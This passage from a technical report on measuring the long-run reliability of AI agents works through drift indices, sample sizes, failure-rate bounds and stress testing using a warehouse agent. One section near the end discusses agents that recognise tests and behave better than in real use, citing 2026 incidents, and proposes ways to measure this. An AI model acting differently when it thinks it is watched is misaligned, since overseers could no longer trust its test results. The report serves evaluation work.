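| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the inputs given to them |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, keeping to assigned roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, human corrections |

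The index rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none. It then averages the three measures in each group and adds up the group averages using the weights:

ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

The first 20 interactions serve as a baseline. After that, a program calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm if the index is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

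A weighted average can hide a serious change in one measure. Rath calls the rate of human correction "the ultimate drift indicator", but it makes up only a third of its group, or about 6.7% of the index. If that rate reached its worst possible value and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. A useful change can also lower the index. If the warehouse agent learns to compare carriers before booking, its choice and order of tools will change, even though its work has improved. The company would also have to replace the coordination group, since its warehouse has only one agent.

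The paper projects from 847 simulated workflows that task success falls by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, when agents drift. The simulation modelled how agents behave rather than observing real ones, so the result depends on its assumptions about drift. Some other reported effects are partly circular. For example, human corrections tripled in drifting systems, but more corrections also lower the index used to identify drift.

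No published study seems to have tested the index on a real deployment. Nicholson discusses it but tested only single replies. Hafez and colleagues cite it in a study of drift that draws on one author's conversations with deployed assistants, but those conversations don't test the index. Until someone compares the index with failures in real use, the threshold of 0.75 has little justification. The individual measures may still be useful as warnings that something has changed.

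### The cost of detecting drift

A company can look for drift by running the same scenarios in two periods and comparing the success rates. Each period needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the calculation is

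n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

A fall in the success rate from 95% to 90% doubles the number of failures, but detecting it takes about 430 runs in each period, or 860 in total. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take more than 8,000 per period. At 22 hours each, 430 warehouse runs would occupy one machine for over a year. The same number of eight-minute tests, at 73 cents each, would take about 57 hours and cost about $310, but they would miss causes of decay that only take effect over a long run.

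The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The company could save time by starting 430 short tests from a saved copy of day 180, but if every copy came from the same long run, the tests would share its notes and mistakes. The result would describe that run, not the agent in general. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by tracking uncertainty across attempts, tasks and scenarios.

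A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj adapts one to find failures that appear after an agent changes. To distinguish a success rate of 95% from one of 90%, the test starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 after each success and by 0.10/0.05 after each failure. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the test reports a lower success rate if the number reaches 16 and no change if it falls to about 0.21. Either four failures or 29 successes in a row at the start would end the test.

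This takes roughly 80 to 100 runs on average, compared with about 150 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Both figures are well below 430, mainly because they are calculated as if the original 95% were known exactly. If the company is unsure of the original rate, it needs more runs.

Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, even if the agent never changes. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method according to how serious each of these errors would be. For the warehouse, a late warning about wrong payments would probably do more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

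### When a steady average hides growing risk

Suppose the warehouse agent handles 1,000 orders in each 50-day period and fails on 50 of them every time. A late delivery costs the company $20, and a payment to the wrong account costs $5,000:

| Days | Success rate | Late deliveries | Wrong payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 95% | 49 | 1 | $5,980 |
| 51–100 | 95% | 47 | 3 | $15,940 |
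| 101–150 | 95% | 42 | 8 | $40,840 |
| 151–200 | 95% | 35 | 15 | $75,700 |

The success rate stays constant while the severity of failures rises almost thirteenfold. A drift test that compared only success rates would miss this change, however many runs it used. Pan and colleagues likewise warn that average success rates don't show how severe the failures are.

The company should therefore track wrong payments separately, though rare failures take longer to measure. The rise from one wrong payment to three could easily be chance, and confirming a change from 0.1% to 0.3% would take about 7,800 orders per period. The rise from one to 15 is very unlikely to be chance. The company can also look for earlier signs, such as how often the agent skips checking a supplier's bank details, even when no money is lost.

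### When the system itself changes

Stability measurements apply only to the configuration tested, so they are no longer valid after a change of model, prompt or tool. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests after updates, because even a minor prompt change can alter an agent's behaviour.

Old results can still suggest which scenarios to run, but the company can't combine them with new results to reach 430 runs. To make comparisons possible, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the versions and the full set-up for each run, including the model, prompts, tools, memory and the rules for recovery and human approval.

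If success falls from 95% in January to 90% in July, these records show what changed, but not which change caused the fall. The company can find out by running the January version in July on the same scenarios. If the old version still succeeds 95% of the time, the update is the likely cause. If it also falls to 90%, the company should look for a change outside the agent, such as in a carrier's website. This works only if the old model is still available, so the company should run both versions side by side before it switches.

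## What test results allow one to say about long-run behaviour

A company that has tested its warehouse agent wants to know how often the agent will fail over the next year. It can estimate this from the test results only by making some assumptions about how failures arise, and those assumptions matter most when the test found no failures.

### The limit after a test without failures

Suppose the agent works for n separate days without failing, and that each day has the same, independent chance p of a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

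(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 days without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the daily failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. An agent that fails on 1% of days has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). The test therefore can't rule out that the agent is very likely to fail within a year, although its true failure rate could be far lower.

To lower the limit to a 5% chance of failure per year, the company would need about 21,300 failure-free days, or 58 years. One machine running the simulator would take about 99 days to cover that period. One failure during a test of n days raises the limit to about 4.7/n per day, or 1.6% per day for a 300-day test.

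Some researchers doubt that software tests justify any conclusion about untested cases. Böhme discusses John Rushby's argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few points and predict the rest because physical behaviour changes gradually, whereas a program can treat two nearly identical inputs in completely different ways. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods don't require gradual behaviour. The 3/n limit, for instance, requires only that tested and future days come from the same distribution. It gives an upper bound on how often unsafe inputs occur, but can't show which inputs are safe.

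### Day 1 and day 200

If the 300 days of testing were 300 separate one-day runs, the company tested only the agent's first day of operation. The result applies to day 200 only if the hazard rate is constant over time.

A Weibull curve shows how much this matters. It gives the share of runs that have not failed by time t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard rate falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The table compares three agents that each have a 0.1% chance of failing on the first day:

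| Hazard rate | κ | Fail within 200 days | Fail within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.7 | 4% | 6% |
| Constant | 1 | 18% | 31% |
| Rising | 1.5 | 94% | 99.9% |

The company can distinguish these agents with full-length runs, but not with any number of one-day runs. If 30 independent runs of 200 days all finish without a failure, the chance of failing within 200 days is at most about 10%, however the failure rate changes over that period. These runs take one machine about four weeks and provide no evidence about what happens after day 200.

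Testers could also start short runs from a later day. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to put the system into a random state typical of each moment they care about and test it there. To do this for day 200, the warehouse company would need notes and histories from many different long runs, so it can't avoid long runs altogether.

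### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents do have a constant hazard rate. He based this on METR's data on how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. If h is the human task time at which an agent succeeds half the time, his model gives

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

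for a task that takes a person time t. This makes h a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, but measured in human working time. One possible explanation is that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them.

Under this model, an agent can be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes.

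The formula doesn't apply to the warehouse, because a late delivery doesn't end the run and the agent can often correct its mistakes. A 200-day run contains about 400 hours of human work, or 25 such half-lives, so the formula would give a success rate of only one in 34 million runs.

Later analyses did not support a constant hazard rate. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to task results and found a shape parameter κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A κ below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate and concluded that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task.

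But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that this kind of data can't show whether it falls. The same pattern appears if some tasks are simply harder than others. Suppose 80 agents each start a different task. Forty tasks are easy and never cause a failure, and 40 are hard, with a constant 50% chance of failure per hour:

| Hour | Still running at the start | Fail during the hour | Hazard rate |
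|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The overall hazard rate falls because agents with hard tasks drop out early, even though no task becomes safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original article.

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. The warehouse company could run one scenario 30 times, record the day each run first fails, and do the same for several other scenarios. A falling hazard rate on METR's tasks shouldn't reassure the company, because few of those tasks take a person more than 16 hours. They therefore provide little evidence about faults that build up over months, such as outdated notes.

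### The time needed to prove very low rates

Aviation engineers faced the problem of testing for very rare failures long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once per 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is far too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

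Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why such a strict requirement is justified. Even with one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

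They also calculate what a failure-free test means to someone with no earlier knowledge of the system. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, and its hazard rate is constant, then

chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for some time therefore has a 50% chance of running that long again. After 300 failure-free days, the warehouse agent has a 45% chance of surviving the next year, compared with 3% at the 3/n limit. The figures differ because the 3/n limit uses the worst failure rate that the test can't rule out, while Littlewood and Strigini average over all possible rates.

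A repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault. If a company fixes a failure on day 250 and then sees 50 clean days, the strictest approach is to count only those 50 days. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 6% a day.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did similar calculations for self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

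That assumes a perfect record. If the cars really had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If they had only 5% fewer, it would need 215 billion miles. Common failures are much easier to study. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the fleet could show that it matched that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

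These arguments show that testing can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates, but they leave open whether it can demonstrate higher ones. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

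Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the aviation requirement takes only 1.32 years of testing. The warehouse agent is fairly slow in this sense. A simulated day takes less than seven minutes, so the company could simulate 58 years in 99 days. However, Butler and Finelli note that checking an output can take longer than producing it, which is often true of AI agents.

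### What earlier evidence can add

A company rarely starts with no knowledge at all. Littlewood and Strigini include earlier knowledge with two numbers, a and b:

chance of surviving a further time t = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

If the prior for the agent's constant failure rate is a gamma distribution with shape a = 1 and rate b, then b acts like failure-free time the company has already observed. Suppose the company's earlier evidence is equivalent to 3,000 failure-free days. Before the test, the agent has an 89% chance of running for a year without failure. After 300 failure-free days of testing, its chance of running for another year without failure is 90%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so the company has to be able to justify it.

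A developer's record with earlier products is one source of evidence about long-run reliability. If all n earlier products met their reliability targets, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes give 90%. The estimate applies only if the new product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A new language model may behave differently from the previous one even if the same team built the agent around it.

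In conservative Bayesian methods, the company states only what it can justify instead of choosing a and b. The calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

For example, suppose the company is 90% sure that the agent fails on no more than one day in 10,000. Before any test, the worst case for the other 10% is that the agent fails immediately, so the chance of a failure within a year is at most 13%. 300 clean days rule out that case. The worst case is then an agent that fails on about 0.24% of days, because it would pass the test about half the time and still probably fail within a year. This lowers the maximum chance of a failure within a year to 6.5%.

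This is far better than the 97% from the 3/n limit, but it depends on the first statement. If the company is only 50% sure that the agent is that reliable, the limit after the same test is 22%.

### Correcting for unusually hard conditions

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a set of disturbances x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate in use is

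P(fail) ≈ (1/n) × Σ 1{run i fails} × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where 1{run i fails} is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. A failure under conditions that the test made 500 times more common therefore counts for only 1/500.

Suppose two carriers go offline together in one of every 1,000 real 200-day periods. The company makes this happen in half of its 200 test runs. Of the 100 runs with a double outage, 30 fail. All 100 runs without one succeed, so the raw failure rate is 15%. Each failed run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate in use is 30 × 0.002 / 200, or 0.03%.

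That figure is useful for failures during double outages, but the company can't claim it as the overall failure rate. The 100 ordinary runs had no failures, which still allows a failure rate of up to 3% in ordinary conditions, 100 times the estimate. Importance sampling improves estimates for the conditions that testers chose to exaggerate, but other conditions still need ordinary runs.

The weights can also become unstable when a test changes something every day. If the chance of a late delivery is 10% a day in use and 20% in the test, each late day multiplies the run's weight by 0.5 and each punctual day by 1.125. Over 200 days, the weights become so uneven that about 184,000 test runs are worth one ordinary run, as measured by the standard effective sample size. It is better to change a few important events, such as the double outage.

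The method also requires real probabilities, which nobody has for hostile messages.

### Why failures found by search are not rates

Search programs make importance sampling harder because they change the sampling distribution, q(x), after every run. If a program finds 40 failures in 2,000 runs, the 2% failure rate reflects how well the program searches. A better program might find 400 in the same agent, many of them slight variations on one another.

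A failure found by search can still give a lower limit on the failure rate. Suppose the disturbances that caused it occur together in one of every 10,000 real runs, and the agent fails half the time when the test is repeated many times with those disturbances. Then these disturbances alone cause about one in 20,000 real runs to fail.

A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Lee and colleagues point out that search methods generally can't prove that failures are absent. Formal verification can prove this for a mathematical model of the system, by checking the model exhaustively or by proof, but it is hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify them first. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to search results either, because it requires runs from a fixed distribution. The company should therefore keep its search separate from a set of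 randomly sampled runs and calculate rates only from the random runs.

### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing tries to make failures appear sooner and then converts test time into time in use. For electronic parts, engineers often heat the part and use the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up the process that causes failure. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 85°C are equivalent to about 11 years at 25°C. This conversion works only if heat speeds up the same process that causes failures in normal use.

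Littlewood and Strigini doubt that stress testing can show how reliable software will be in normal use. Software failures come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of one stress. Even when something does act like a stress, such as the load on an operating system, nobody understands its effect well enough to convert results from one environment to another. They therefore consider stress testing more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability.

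There seems to be no general relation between stress and time for AI agents either, but the company can propose one for a particular kind of failure. For example, if one in five test messages is fraudulent instead of one in 10,000, the agent receives 2,000 times as many fraudulent messages per day. If each had the same, independent chance of success, one test day would equal 2,000 real days for this type of failure. But the chance may differ between the test and real use, because an agent that sees fraud all day may become more suspicious than one that rarely sees it.

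Instruction loss during compaction has a similar problem. If the harness compacts the agent's history every 16,000 tokens instead of every 160,000, the agent goes through 50 compactions in 20 simulated days instead of 200 days. But summaries tend to keep more of a short history, so these 50 compactions probably lose fewer instructions than 50 at the longer interval would.

The closest existing work, a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman cited by Pan and colleagues, measured how many turns pass before a model under adversarial pressure contradicts itself. Abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised the hazard rate, and statistical models of the time to failure could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer. These results relate stress to failure within a conversation, but not over months of real use. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues give accelerated testing the more modest purpose of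 learning how performance declines and checking that the surrounding system detects, contains and recovers from failures.

A company could test a proposed relation between stress and time to failure by measuring failure times at three levels of stress, predicting the failure time at the normal level, and comparing the prediction with full-length runs. If the two agree, it could use shorter tests for similar versions of the agent. A new model might respond differently to the same stress, so the company would have to repeat the comparison.

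### Confirming weak spots on fresh tasks

Test campaigns often look for the conditions in which an agent does worst. This makes weak spots look worse than they are, because chance affects which condition ranks last. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in each of 20 conditions, and testers run each condition 30 times. There is a 78% chance that at least one condition shows a failure rate of 20% or more. A report on that condition alone would suggest that the agent is weaker there, even though its true failure rate is the same in all 20.

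The remedy is to use one set of tasks to identify a suspected weakness and a separate set to measure it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 80 tasks from τ-bench in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*. They compared three workflows, or ways of organising an agent's work. The basic workflow alternates between reasoning and tool calls, another adds a plan and a model that checks the work, and the third asks for approval before irreversible actions. They ran each workflow twice on every task, for 480 runs in total.

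One study used 40 tasks to pick the best workflow and to look for types of task where its advantage shrank, then tested these choices unchanged on another 40. With the model Qwen3-8B, the workflow with planning and checking beat the basic one by 3.75 percentage points on the first set, which is only three more successes in 80 runs. There was no difference between the two workflows on the second set.

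With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the workflow that asks for approval won on the first set, but its 2.5-point lead on the fresh tasks was too small to confirm an advantage. When Xu and colleagues repeated the search for weak spots on resampled versions of the first set, it kept selecting different types of task. Its best stability scores were 0.37 and 0.27 for the two models, well below the 0.60 they had required in advance.

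These results leave open whether planning and checking help. With 40 fresh tasks, the study had only about a 4% to 11% chance of detecting a real ten-point effect, depending on the statistical method. Even with 200 tasks, the chance would have been below 50%. Many tasks also failed under every workflow, so they couldn't show a difference between workflows.

Xu and colleagues point out that more runs of the same tasks wouldn't have solved this. Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary on a given task, but not how it handles other tasks. The warehouse company should therefore confirm a suspected weakness by testing the agent with new suppliers and order lists.

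### Assumptions that more runs cannot fix

All these calculations treat the test as a fair sample of real use, and a larger sample doesn't make it fairer. Suppose 2% of real days contain something that the simulator can't produce, such as a strike at a port. After n failure-free simulated days, the upper limit on the real daily failure rate is

0.98 × 3/n + 0.02

which is about 3% for 300 days. Even with unlimited testing, it never falls below 2%. To lower it further, the company has to improve the simulator or gather evidence about strikes in some other way. Failures that the oracle can't recognise are a similar problem, because, as Böhme notes, statistical guarantees cover only the failures that the test can detect.

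The limits also depend on the system staying the same, but a model provider may replace the model, and a carrier may change its website. Drift detection can show that something has changed but can't make the old results valid again.

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit of about 3/n still allows a success rate of 1% per attempt. At that rate, another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The limit also assumes that the success rate stays constant, which may not hold if an attacker learns from each attempt, as the adaptive attackers of Kurakin and colleagues do.

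An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises 60% of test days and never fails on those. If its real failure rate is 5%, the test shows only 2%. In a test without failures, only the 40% of days that it didn't recognise are informative, so 300 clean days count as 120 and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2.5%.

The 2026 incidents at Anthropic showed that agents do consider whether they are in a test and can reach the wrong answer. But these few cases come from an unusual kind of test, so they can't show how often a warehouse agent would recognise a simulation.

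The company could measure whether the agent recognises tests by mixing records of real warehouse days with simulated ones and asking the agent to tell them apart. It should also compare the agent's behaviour in matched scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, because an agent may recognise a test only when asked, or may recognise it without acting differently.

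### Evidence from real use

Records of real use don't depend on a simulator, but they need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or orders handled. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies would have ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile.

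The events also varied more from month to month than independent events would, about twice as much in Waymo's case. An apparent improvement of about 2% a month looked weakly convincing if the events were assumed to be independent, but Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero after allowing for the extra variation. The 3/n limit also assumes independence, so 300 warehouse days that share one outdated note provide much less evidence than 300 independent days.

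Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies as a step between testing and wide use. In a pilot, the warehouse company could let the agent handle a small share of its orders, with a cap on each payment, and record failures per 1,000 orders. The results would apply to real conditions, but a short pilot would provide no evidence about the agent's second year.

The table lists the evidence that the company needs for four different claims:

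| Claim | Evidence needed | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One confirmed failure, plus evidence that the same conditions can occur in use | The agent paid a fraudster once |
| The failure rate under tested conditions | Independent runs from a fixed distribution, a measured oracle error rate, and fresh tasks for any condition chosen after seeing results | No failures in 30 runs of 200 days, so at most about 10% of such runs fail |
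| The failure rate in use | An operational profile or known weights, plus evidence that the simulator is realistic and that the agent behaves the same outside tests; or enough real use with recorded exposure | Failures per 1,000 orders in a pilot, compared with the rate in simulation |
| Safety over years | Evidence for the rate in use, plus full-length runs or a proven relation between stress and time, strong earlier evidence if the required rate is very low, new tests after changes, and continued monitoring | Multi-year simulated runs, checked against real records each year and repeated when the model changes |
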